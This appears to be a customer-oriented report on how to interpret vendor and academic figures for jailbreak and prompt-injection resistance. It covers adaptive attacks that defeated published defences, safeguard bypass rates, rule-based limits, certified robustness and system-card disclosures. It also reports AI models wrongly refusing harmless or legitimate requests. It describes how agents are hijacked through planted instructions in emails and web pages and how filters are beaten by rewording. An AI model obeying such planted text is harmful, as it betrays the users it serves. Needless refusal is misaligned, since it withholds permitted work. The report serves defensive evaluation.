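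The first condition fails most often on the number of attempts. One well-known paper reported success rates of 89% for its jailbreak method and 31% for a rival on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the rival had one. To test the effect of repetition alone, they sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model and sampled 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes answers highly random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 sophisticated jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

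An attack success rate also depends on its denominator. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the Gray Swan competition from which the benchmark attacks came. About 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. The rate was 12.7% when counted by user session, in which a participant could make several attempts. It was 100% when counted by type of harmful behaviour, because participants got every model to show every behaviour at least once. Anthropic's browser test counts only the attacks that the model came across, because models take different routes through a website and some never open the page with the planted text. This is a sensible way to measure how a model responds to an attack, but it doesn't reflect how well a model avoids hostile pages, which a customer might care about.

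Tests also differ in what the attacker must achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found some that no reasonable policy would forbid, such as a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A high success rate on such a set mostly shows that models answer harmless questions. In Anthropic's system card, success rates rose for every model when Gray Swan added jailbreaks and direct prompt injection to a test that had contained only indirect attacks. A vendor whose published figure covers only indirect attacks will look better than one that reports the combined result.

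An attack's strength depends partly on how carefully the testers tuned it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tried 36 versions of one jailbreak on the open model Mistral-7B. The best version succeeded on 81% of requests, about five times the average across versions. For every request, at least one version succeeded. A vendor that tests its product against one version picked at random could report a much lower rate than a vendor that searches for the best one, even if the products are equally vulnerable.

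An attack success rate also depends on the judge that decides which responses count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, for which models have little training data, and sent them to three small open models. The success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that looked only for words of refusal, and 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. For one of the three models, the researchers read the 50 responses that a scoring program had ranked highest, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For several other attacks, the language-model judge found more successes than a third judge did, so it was not stricter in every case. The study did not check any of the judges against human labels, so the result shows how much they disagree more than which one is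 right.

The attack success rate also depends on the system's settings. Chouldechova and colleagues found that as they made a model's answers more random, the rate for one attempt stayed close to 20% over most of the range. But the rate within 49 attempts climbed, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A test at the least random setting could miss this weakness in a product that runs at a more random one. For agents, the rate also depends on the kind of work. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6, which did badly in a graphical interface, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment.

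The most reliable way to compare two products is to have one tester run the same attacks on both, with the same goals and number of attempts, and with each product set up as the customer would use it. The tester also needs to measure the judge's errors separately for each product. A customer who has only the vendors' own reports can still learn from them where each product failed, but can rank the products by their headline rates only if the reports show that the tests match.

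### The attacker's cost and the user's inconvenience

A system's resistance can also be described by how much money and work a successful attack takes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. A program that sends text to a public chatbot might make those attempts for a few dollars. The same 1% is a much stronger deterrent if each attempt takes an hour of skilled work and a new account, because the vendor closes accounts that send suspicious messages. The attack success rate within 100 attempts would be the same in both cases.

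Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting how success grows with the attacker's budget. They note that counting attempts can hide large differences in effort, since some methods use additional models to write and revise each attack. Computing time and the amount of text processed are better measures for automated attacks, and testers can record hours for human attackers.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked argument for how a developer might show that its safeguards keep risk low, uses time in this way. It relies on two curves that give an attacker's chance of success after a given number of days, one with safeguards and one without. It then simulates the public release of a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different requests. From that day, attackers keep their progress and continue along the no-safeguards curve. The simulation captures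 the main weakness of measuring attackers' effort, which is that the first attacker may spend months finding a method that later attackers can copy with almost no effort. An estimate of effort therefore needs a date, and the vendor needs a plan for when the method becomes public.

A vendor can improve either measure by blocking more harmless requests, so a customer also needs the rate of wrongly blocked requests for the same version and settings. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both rates for the company's first open-weight model, which refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, failing to comply with nearly one in five. These averages cover several categories of harm, so the harmless requests probably touched on sensitive subjects, and the model is likely to fail on a smaller share of requests in ordinary office work.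 A new version can also do better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, in coding tests related to cybersecurity, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

Because most requests are harmless, even a low rate of wrong blocks can affect many people. Suppose the email assistant handles 100,000 emails a year, of which 2,000 contain planted instructions. A new filter cuts the attack success rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, which prevents about 8 successful attacks a year. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the 98,000 harmless emails, staff will lose 980 emails a year or have to recover them by hand. A company might accept that trade if its assistant can send payments, but probably not if the assistant only sorts newsletters.

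## Does a good test result hold against a stronger attacker?

A good test result often does not hold against a stronger attacker. A vendor has to settle on a defence before selling it, and an attacker can then study it and design an attack to beat it. Suppose the vendor of the email assistant adds a filter that catches 99 of 100 known injection attacks. An attacker who wants customer records can buy an account on the same product, write a new attack email, and reword it until the filter lets it through.

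Researchers call such attacks adaptive, but *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two senses in which they use the word. In machine learning, it usually means that the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. In computer security, it usually means that the attacker keeps trying and learns from the target's responses. A vendor that reports "adaptive testing" may have tested against only one of these kinds of attacker.

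### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken 12 published defences. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero.

| Approach | Defences | What the defence does | Success of adaptive attacks |
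|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Adds text to the prompt, such as a second copy of the user's request | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate model to look for attacks | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
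| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Runs a secret test of whether outside text has taken over the model | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks came from programs that revised their attempts in response to the target, and others came from people. They checked the successes by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool the scoring program instead of the defence. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

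The researchers mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used. For jailbreaks this was HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. For prompt injection it was either AgentDojo, which simulates workplaces, or a simpler test without tools. The criterion for a successful attack therefore varied. An attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, while an attack in AgentDojo had to make an agent take a harmful action. The researchers warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable and say they did not set out to rank the defences.

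The AgentDojo results are the closest to a controlled comparison. The same automated search attacked seven of the defences in 80 scenarios, with up to 800 attempts at each scenario. The table gives some results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median attempts before a success | Ordinary tasks completed |
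|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Against the fixed attack, MELON and PIGuard both look perfect. PIGuard made the attacker work harder, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini are an even stronger reason not to rely on fixed tests. The fixed attack never succeeded against that model, with or without a defence, so a vendor could have added any of the seven defences and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one.

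The researchers conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. The 47% came from Spotlighting, which is one of these defences, so they may help a little on some models. But the search ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot from run to run.

Knowing how the defence worked helped attackers, but they could often succeed without that knowledge. On one of Meta's Llama models, the search beat MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of how it works and 95% of the time with full knowledge. In the tests of filters, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial product would probably not show.

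The human part of the study was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Together they beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attacked. The search succeeded in 69% of those. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario while the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

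Most individual submissions still failed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, the share rose on five of the six models, probably more because the participants differed in skill and persistence than because the filter did any harm.

### The same pattern before and since

Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on 100 cases in which planted text tried to make an agent harm its user or steal data. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. One detector caught 61% of the original attacks on an agent but only 1% of the adaptive ones.

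The agents ran on two small open models, and the attacker had full access to the models and the defences, which outsiders do not have with most commercial products. On the agent built on Llama, the original attacks had worked only 9% of the time even without a defence, so the adaptive attacks did far better against a defended agent than the original ones had against an undefended one. This happened because the original attacks were a poor measure of the agent's weakness, not because the defences made it weaker.

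JBShield, a more recent example, looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes an attack designed for it that succeeded 46% of the time on average across five configurations of one Llama model. Derya and Sunar then built their own defence. Their best attack on it, designed with full knowledge of how it works, succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. That is a better test than JBShield had received, but so far only the people who built the new defence have tried to break it.

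### What extra layers add

Most of the defences that failed were single research techniques, but a commercial product may combine several. Suppose an email assistant's filter misses one hostile email in ten, and the model, tested without the filter, follows the instructions in one in ten. If the two layers fail independently, one hostile email in a hundred succeeds. An adaptive attacker looks for wording that defeats both layers, so the attacker's success rate is likely to be higher than that.

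*The Attacker Moves Second* includes a few such combinations. The search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injection, and in 64% when the researchers added PIGuard. Adding PIGuard also raised the median number of attempts before a success from 37 to 93, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 73% to 38%. The researchers regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they found that stacking more of them did not solve the underlying problem.

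Anthropic has more encouraging results for a narrower task. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A check that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger check, which combines similar monitoring with a separate classifier. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In more than 1,700 hours, no tester got answers to all eight that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the company's earlier system.

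Tests of earlier versions suggest that attacks took longer to find when the filters were better. Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the previous generation and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. When Anthropic had the filter judge each answer together with the question, testers found one, which took 100 hours. The comparison is weak evidence because it relies on a single jailbreak of the second system, and the testers put different amounts of effort into the two systems.

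According to a footnote in the same paper, an intermediate version had also survived Anthropic's bounty programme without anyone getting full answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version's clean record is therefore good evidence that an attack takes many hours of skilled work, but much weaker evidence that no attack exists. The record also concerns users who ask for weapons information, so the buyer of an email assistant can't infer from it how the assistant will treat instructions hidden in a stranger's message.

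### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

Another approach is to set fixed limits on what the model can do, as David C recommends. *The Attacker Moves Second* leaves out one family of such designs, in which the agent decides on its actions before reading any outside text. The researchers skipped them because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that these designs suit only some tasks. An email assistant could summarise an inbox this way, but it would struggle with a request to "do what this customer asks", because the customer's email determines the actions.

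Fixed rules work best when the thing to prevent is easy to recognise. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid secrets in an application's instructions and ran more than 20,000 attacks, using a program that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each response before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose product the paper recommends. The task also suits a fixed rule, because the code can look for a known secret. A rule that recognises every harmful change to a customer record would be much harder to write.

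Google's *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write new rules for each task. The model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's actions against the rules. If a user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the agent must first look up the transactions, and can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear there. A simple list of permitted tools would allow the payment tool and so let a hijacked agent pay anyone.

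Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controls the agent, and checked whether the rules still leave any way to reach the attacker's goal. They did not measure how often an attack fools the agent. The rules blocked 93% to 95% of 949 combinations of task and attacker's goal in AgentDojo, depending on which model wrote them. A list of permitted tools blocked 83% to 87%. In Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, the attacker's goals mostly needed the same tools as the user's task. There the rules blocked 65% of 212 attacks and the list blocked 32%. The rules disrupted normal work only slightly, with agents completing one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without rules.

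A cleverer injection would not change these figures much, because the test already gives the attacker control of the agent. But the figures depend on correct rules and on enforcement code that nobody can bypass. A vague request produces loose rules, and a hijacked agent can still refuse to work or misuse an action that the rules allow. The figures also depend partly on the judgement of the researchers, who decided by hand the cases that their automated checks left open.

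The quality of the rules matters just as much in other designs. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed up For*, apply limits while a diffusion language model is still composing an action. This kind of model drafts a whole response and then refines it. Adaptive attacks never succeeded when the rules were accurate. Software errors can also undo a sound design. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests CaMeL, which labels untrusted data and tracks where it goes. Attacks that planted misleading data succeeded 23.1% of the time because the software lost the labels at one step. They never succeeded against a stricter version of CaMeL. Another design, which plans before it acts, cut the success rate only from 49.1% to 40.7%, because such attacks can work without changing the agent's plan.

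Attackers have had much less practice against these designs than against filters and trained models. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that developers have tested these designs mostly on fixed attacks, the method that had made the earlier defences look strong. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks an agent's actions against rules that a model writes and updates. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack, which tried to trick the rule-writing model into loosening the rules, succeeded 2.6% of the time.

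Progent held up, but the test used only one handwritten attack on a small, weak model. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the low attack success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack, down from 45%. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of design.

Limits are also harder to set for an agent that works through a command line. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that read files, install software and contact servers by typing commands into a single tool. Permitting or forbidding that tool is useless as a safeguard, so the rules have to distinguish between commands. Tiffany and colleagues had the same difficulty with Toolathlon, so they required rules about individual commands and switched off a tool that could run any program the agent wrote.

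A customer choosing between a restrictive design and a better-trained model will find little direct evidence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) explains that current benchmarks do not compare the two fairly. In some tasks, planning ahead makes the attack irrelevant, but in others it deprives the agent of information it needs. Adaptive tests also take a lot of work, because each case requires its own search for an attack that works against the finished defence.

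### Can anyone prove that a system is robust?

For some AI systems, researchers can prove that no attack within a stated limit will work, which they call certified robustness. The "certificate" is a calculation about one model's response to one input. It is unrelated to an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate, which concerns how a company manages security or AI. A customer who reads that a model is "certified" needs to ask which kind the vendor means.

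The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, which researchers developed mainly for classifiers. To label an image, the software makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image barely alters the overall mix of noisy copies, so a label that wins by a wide margin will still win. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the size of the change that the label is guaranteed to survive as

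r = (σ / 2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>1</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>2</sub>))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The share of noisy copies that receive the winning label is at least p<sub>1</sub>, and the runner-up's share is at most p<sub>2</sub>. Both bounds are cautious estimates from the sample. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The radius r is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values in the image.

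Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, p<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and p<sub>2</sub> is 0.1. Then Φ<sup>−1</sup> gives 1.28 and −1.28, and r is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. No change smaller than 0.64 can alter the label, unless the sample was misleading, which is unlikely. No attack test can provide this guarantee, which covers even attacks that nobody has invented.

But 0.64 is a small distance. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who changes every colour value equally can change each by only about 0.17% of its range, which is less than one step of brightness on an ordinary screen. A sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each colour value there by half its range moves the image a distance of about 8.7, far outside the guarantee.

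Cullen and colleagues argue that such certificates do not establish security even for images. A certificate shows that the label would stay the same for similar images, not that the label is right. If an attacker has already altered a stop sign so that the classifier sees a speed limit sign, the wrong label can also be certified. They give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and assigns the same label to 75% of the noisy copies of any image. If the rest all get one other label and σ is 0.5, the formula gives every image a radius of 0.34.

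They also point out that the usual certificates do not cover rotated images, backdoors or stolen models. Certificates may help an attacker who can see them, by showing where not to search. They worry most that customers will hear the word "guarantee" and drop other protections, which they call "security theater". In their view, an input's failure to get a certificate is the only reliable information a customer can act on.

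That seems too strong for one kind of customer. Someone who knows that the original image is clean and correctly labelled, and that attackers can make only tiny changes, gets real protection. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against attackers with such limits, but few attackers are this limited.

The method transfers poorly to language models. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the noise in the formula has no clear meaning for text. A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. SmoothLLM, the first defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks, instead changes characters in copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025),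 which proposes a weaker certificate that gives a probability, this rarely holds in practice because attack success rates decline gradually as more characters change. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis that applies to any smoothing defence of this type.

Even with better mathematics, it would be unclear how to measure the distance between two texts. Adding "not" to an instruction changes four characters, counting the space, and reverses its meaning, while a complete paraphrase may change nearly every character and keep the meaning. The limit on small changes also fits an attacker who must pass off an altered image as the original, but a stranger who emails the assistant can write the whole message from scratch.

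## What do vendors report about attack tests?

Nobody can prove that a language model resists attack, so customers have to rely on test results, most of which come from vendors. By spring 2026, Anthropic had published prompt-injection rates for four kinds of use, OpenAI had published one score for one kind of use, Google had claimed an improvement without giving a rate, and Meta had published a rate for its filters. OpenAI has published more since then, but the companies still use different tests, so customers can seldom compare their figures directly.

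### How results reach a customer

System cards are the main public source on vendors' attack tests, and they can be very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 has 244 pages, and its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319. Google DeepMind puts full results in safety reports and summaries in shorter model cards. One card may also depend on another, as when Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for details of the architecture and training data.

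Companies also revise their cards. OpenAI added prompt-injection results to its GPT-5.6 card on 3 August 2026, after Anthropic had published its own results for the same model. A customer who saved OpenAI's card in July would not have the added results. Public cards usually leave out most of the attack texts, which could help attackers, so readers can't judge how good the attacks were. The cards describe the provider's own model and products, and seldom cover what other companies build with the model.

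A trust portal is a website where a vendor keeps certificates, audit reports and security policies for its customers, often behind a confidentiality agreement. Most of this material concerns the company's processes and infrastructure. The portal may hold a summary of a penetration test, but that test may not have included attacks on the model.

Some vendors share a summary of a red-teaming exercise under a confidentiality agreement. For the email assistant, this could be the most useful document, because the testers may have attacked the finished product with its tools and permissions. But a summary that lists "two serious findings, both fixed" leaves out how many attacks the testers tried and whether they looked for new attacks after the fixes. The agreement may also stop the customer from showing the summary to an outside expert.

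Customers can ask for missing details in a security questionnaire, but the vendor's staff often give short answers without evidence. A vendor can answer "yes" to "Do you test for prompt injection?" whether it ran a fixed list of attacks once or paid experts to attack its product for a month. The customer will learn more by asking which version the testers attacked, how many attempts they made at each goal, and how many succeeded.

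### Four companies, four kinds of disclosure

VentureBeat compared what the four companies had published about prompt injection by spring 2026. The table is based on that comparison, which covers Meta's open Llama models but not the newer Muse Spark.

| | Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 | Meta, Llama filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of result | Attack success rates | Robustness score | Claim of "increased resistance" | Attack success rates |
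| Uses tested | Tools, coding, computer use, browser | Connectors | No results by use | Simulated tasks in AgentDojo |
| Number of attempts | Up to 100 or 200 in some tests | One score, no breakdown | No figures | One rate, no breakdown |
| Safeguards off and on | Both | No comparison | No figures | Both |
| Attacks | Adaptive attacks and a benchmark | Known attacks | No tests reported | Public benchmark |
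| Public bounty for prompt injection | One week | None | None found | None found |

OpenAI's single score covers connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email and file storage and are the use closest to the email assistant. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4, which means the share of attacks that succeeded rose nearly twentyfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI did not describe this as a step backwards, whereas Anthropic did say that Opus 4.8 had done worse than Opus 4.7 in coding.

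OpenAI's test used attacks that were already known, which limits what a high score can show. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests, meaning they do so well that the tests barely distinguish between them.

Meta reports that two filters for its open models together cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. One of the filters belongs to the PromptGuard family, which did little to stop the adaptive search in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Meta's result is therefore good evidence that the filters protect against the benchmark's standard attacks, but poor evidence that they would stop an attacker who studies them.

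Google's claim of increased resistance is not enough to estimate how many incidents to expect. A model that follows 20% of planted instructions is more resistant than one that follows 40%, but few companies would let it read email from strangers. OpenAI similarly describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and attacks by internal and external testers. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%.

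Customers would not learn much more if all four companies named more outside testers. VentureBeat reports that more than 400 people spent over 5,000 hours attacking the original GPT-5, and that four outside organisations, including UK AISI, tested Gemini 3. The hours are some evidence of effort, but customers can't tell from them how many attacks worked or whether anyone tried to plant instructions in an email.

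Even Anthropic's detailed disclosures are hard to compare from one system card to the next. With Opus 4.6, the company stopped reporting results for direct prompt injection because it considered indirect attacks the more relevant threat to businesses. It then used a new benchmark as part of its evidence that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Both changes may still have improved the evidence about each new model.

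### What the newest cards add

All three companies that released new flagship models this autumn published safety documents for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on static jailbreaks, jailbreaks that develop over several turns of conversation, and prompt injection. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers the same subjects. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones.

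The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out on 17 November and includes a change log. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its sections on resistance to jailbreaks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November card, including a section on prompt injection against agents.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on how the company measures the severity of jailbreaks, on resistance to them in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm, and on outside testing. The jailbreak tests concern users who try to misuse the model, but the buyer of an email assistant is more worried about strangers who try to misuse it through an employee's inbox. Google DeepMind described its approach to that second problem in a separate paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), so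 a customer who reads only the documents released with a model can miss relevant work.

Information about wrongly blocked requests is often less precise. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass requests on some sensitive topics to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that these safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrong block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out in September, describes safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so an office that mostly handles invoices would probably see far fewer wrong blocks than a biology laboratory.

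### Anthropic's browser test

The Opus 4.8 card shows how much a result can depend on safeguards. Anthropic had professional red-teamers make ten attempts to attack the model in each of 129 web environments not used in its training. According to VentureBeat, 31.5% of attempts succeeded with extended reasoning and no safeguards. Adding safeguards lowered the rate to 0.5%. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attempt succeeded.

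The safeguards therefore prevented about 98% of the successful attacks. They helped less in coding, where Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade ran the attacks. There they cut the success rate for a single attempt from 7.03% to 2.09%, a reduction of about 70%. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, they cut the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a reduction of about 27%. This last result comes from an older model and allows many more attempts, so it doesn't show that safeguards work worse in graphical interfaces. Because the reductions vary this much, a customer can't assume that the improvement in one test applies to another.

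The model itself also improved. Without safeguards, the browser attacks had succeeded 50.7% of the time against the earlier Sonnet 4.6, compared with 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. Still, most of an Opus 4.8 customer's protection in the browser came from the safeguards. VentureBeat describes the attackers as adapting in real time. The 0.5% figure is stronger evidence if they could adapt to the safeguards as well as to the model.

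Those safeguards came with Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, but not with Opus 4.8 accessed through the API. Two customers could therefore both use "Opus 4.8 in a browser" while one's product was closer to the 0.5% end of the range and the other's was closer to 31.5%.

### OpenAI's direct and indirect tests

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 differ sharply between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol, one of the model's three versions, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. Indirect attacks, which arrived through the model's tools, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

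The second set of figures applies to the email assistant. If it receives 2,000 emails with planted instructions in a year, a rate of 0.05% gives one successful attack and 3.77% gives about 75. Neither number is a forecast, because real attacks will differ from OpenAI's test attacks, but a vendor that quoted only the direct rate would lead its customers to greatly underestimate the risk.

The direct rate is also weaker evidence about attacks that GPT-Red, the model that generated the test attacks, did not find. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by rewarding it for finding prompts that made other models break their higher-priority instructions, then used its attacks to improve the defences of GPT-5.6. The low rate shows that this training worked against GPT-Red. One of GPT-Red's techniques had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeded less than 10% of the time against Sol.

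### A comparison published by a competitor

In July 2026, Anthropic published a rare comparison of several companies' models on the same test. The figures below come from its Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). They give the chance that an indirect prompt injection attack succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
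|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker was therefore more likely to succeed with one attempt against Sol than with fifteen against Opus 5.

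Gray Swan probably built the benchmark behind the July figures. A month earlier, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, and in the July figures only the newer Opus 5 does better. An outside benchmark is reassuring because Anthropic could not design the tests to suit its own models. But if the benchmark drew on attacks that Gray Swan had already shared with developers, the results would depend partly on how much each developer had trained against them.

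How much of the ranking a customer can trust depends on the number of scenarios, which the quoted passage does not give. Even with only 50 scenarios, there would be one success against Opus 5 and ten against GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap wide enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Ruling out chance as the reason for the smaller gap between Opus 5 (2.0%) and Mythos 5 (2.6%) would take roughly 5,000 independent scenarios for each model.

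Anthropic also competes with the companies whose models ranked below its own. It decided which test to publish and, as the tester, would normally have chosen the settings for its rivals' models. Nothing suggests that it chose them unfairly, and it published the weaker results of its own Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. But a company that came last would have little reason to publish the comparison, so customers will tend to see the tests that the publisher won.

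In OpenAI's own indirect tests, Luna was the hardest of its three models to attack and Sol the easiest, while in Anthropic's card Sol was the hardest and Luna by far the easiest. OpenAI's rates lie within one percentage point of each other, so its ranking could easily change with a different set of attacks. Anthropic's rates range from 20.0% to 43.9%, a difference that is much harder to dismiss. A customer choosing between Luna and Sol for an email assistant would still find that the two companies' results favor different models, and would need to find out which test used attacks more like the ones it expects.

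### The effect of one setting

Changing a model's settings can affect its results as much as switching to a different model. Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security products, used the same software to test 15 proprietary models or configurations from five companies. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) reports that attacks developed over several turns of conversation succeeded 88.3% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, and 43.5% of the time with it switched on. Cisco found no public benchmark or model card that reported this difference.

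Cisco ran 1,456 multi-turn conversations. If it divided them evenly, each configuration had about 97, so such a large gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

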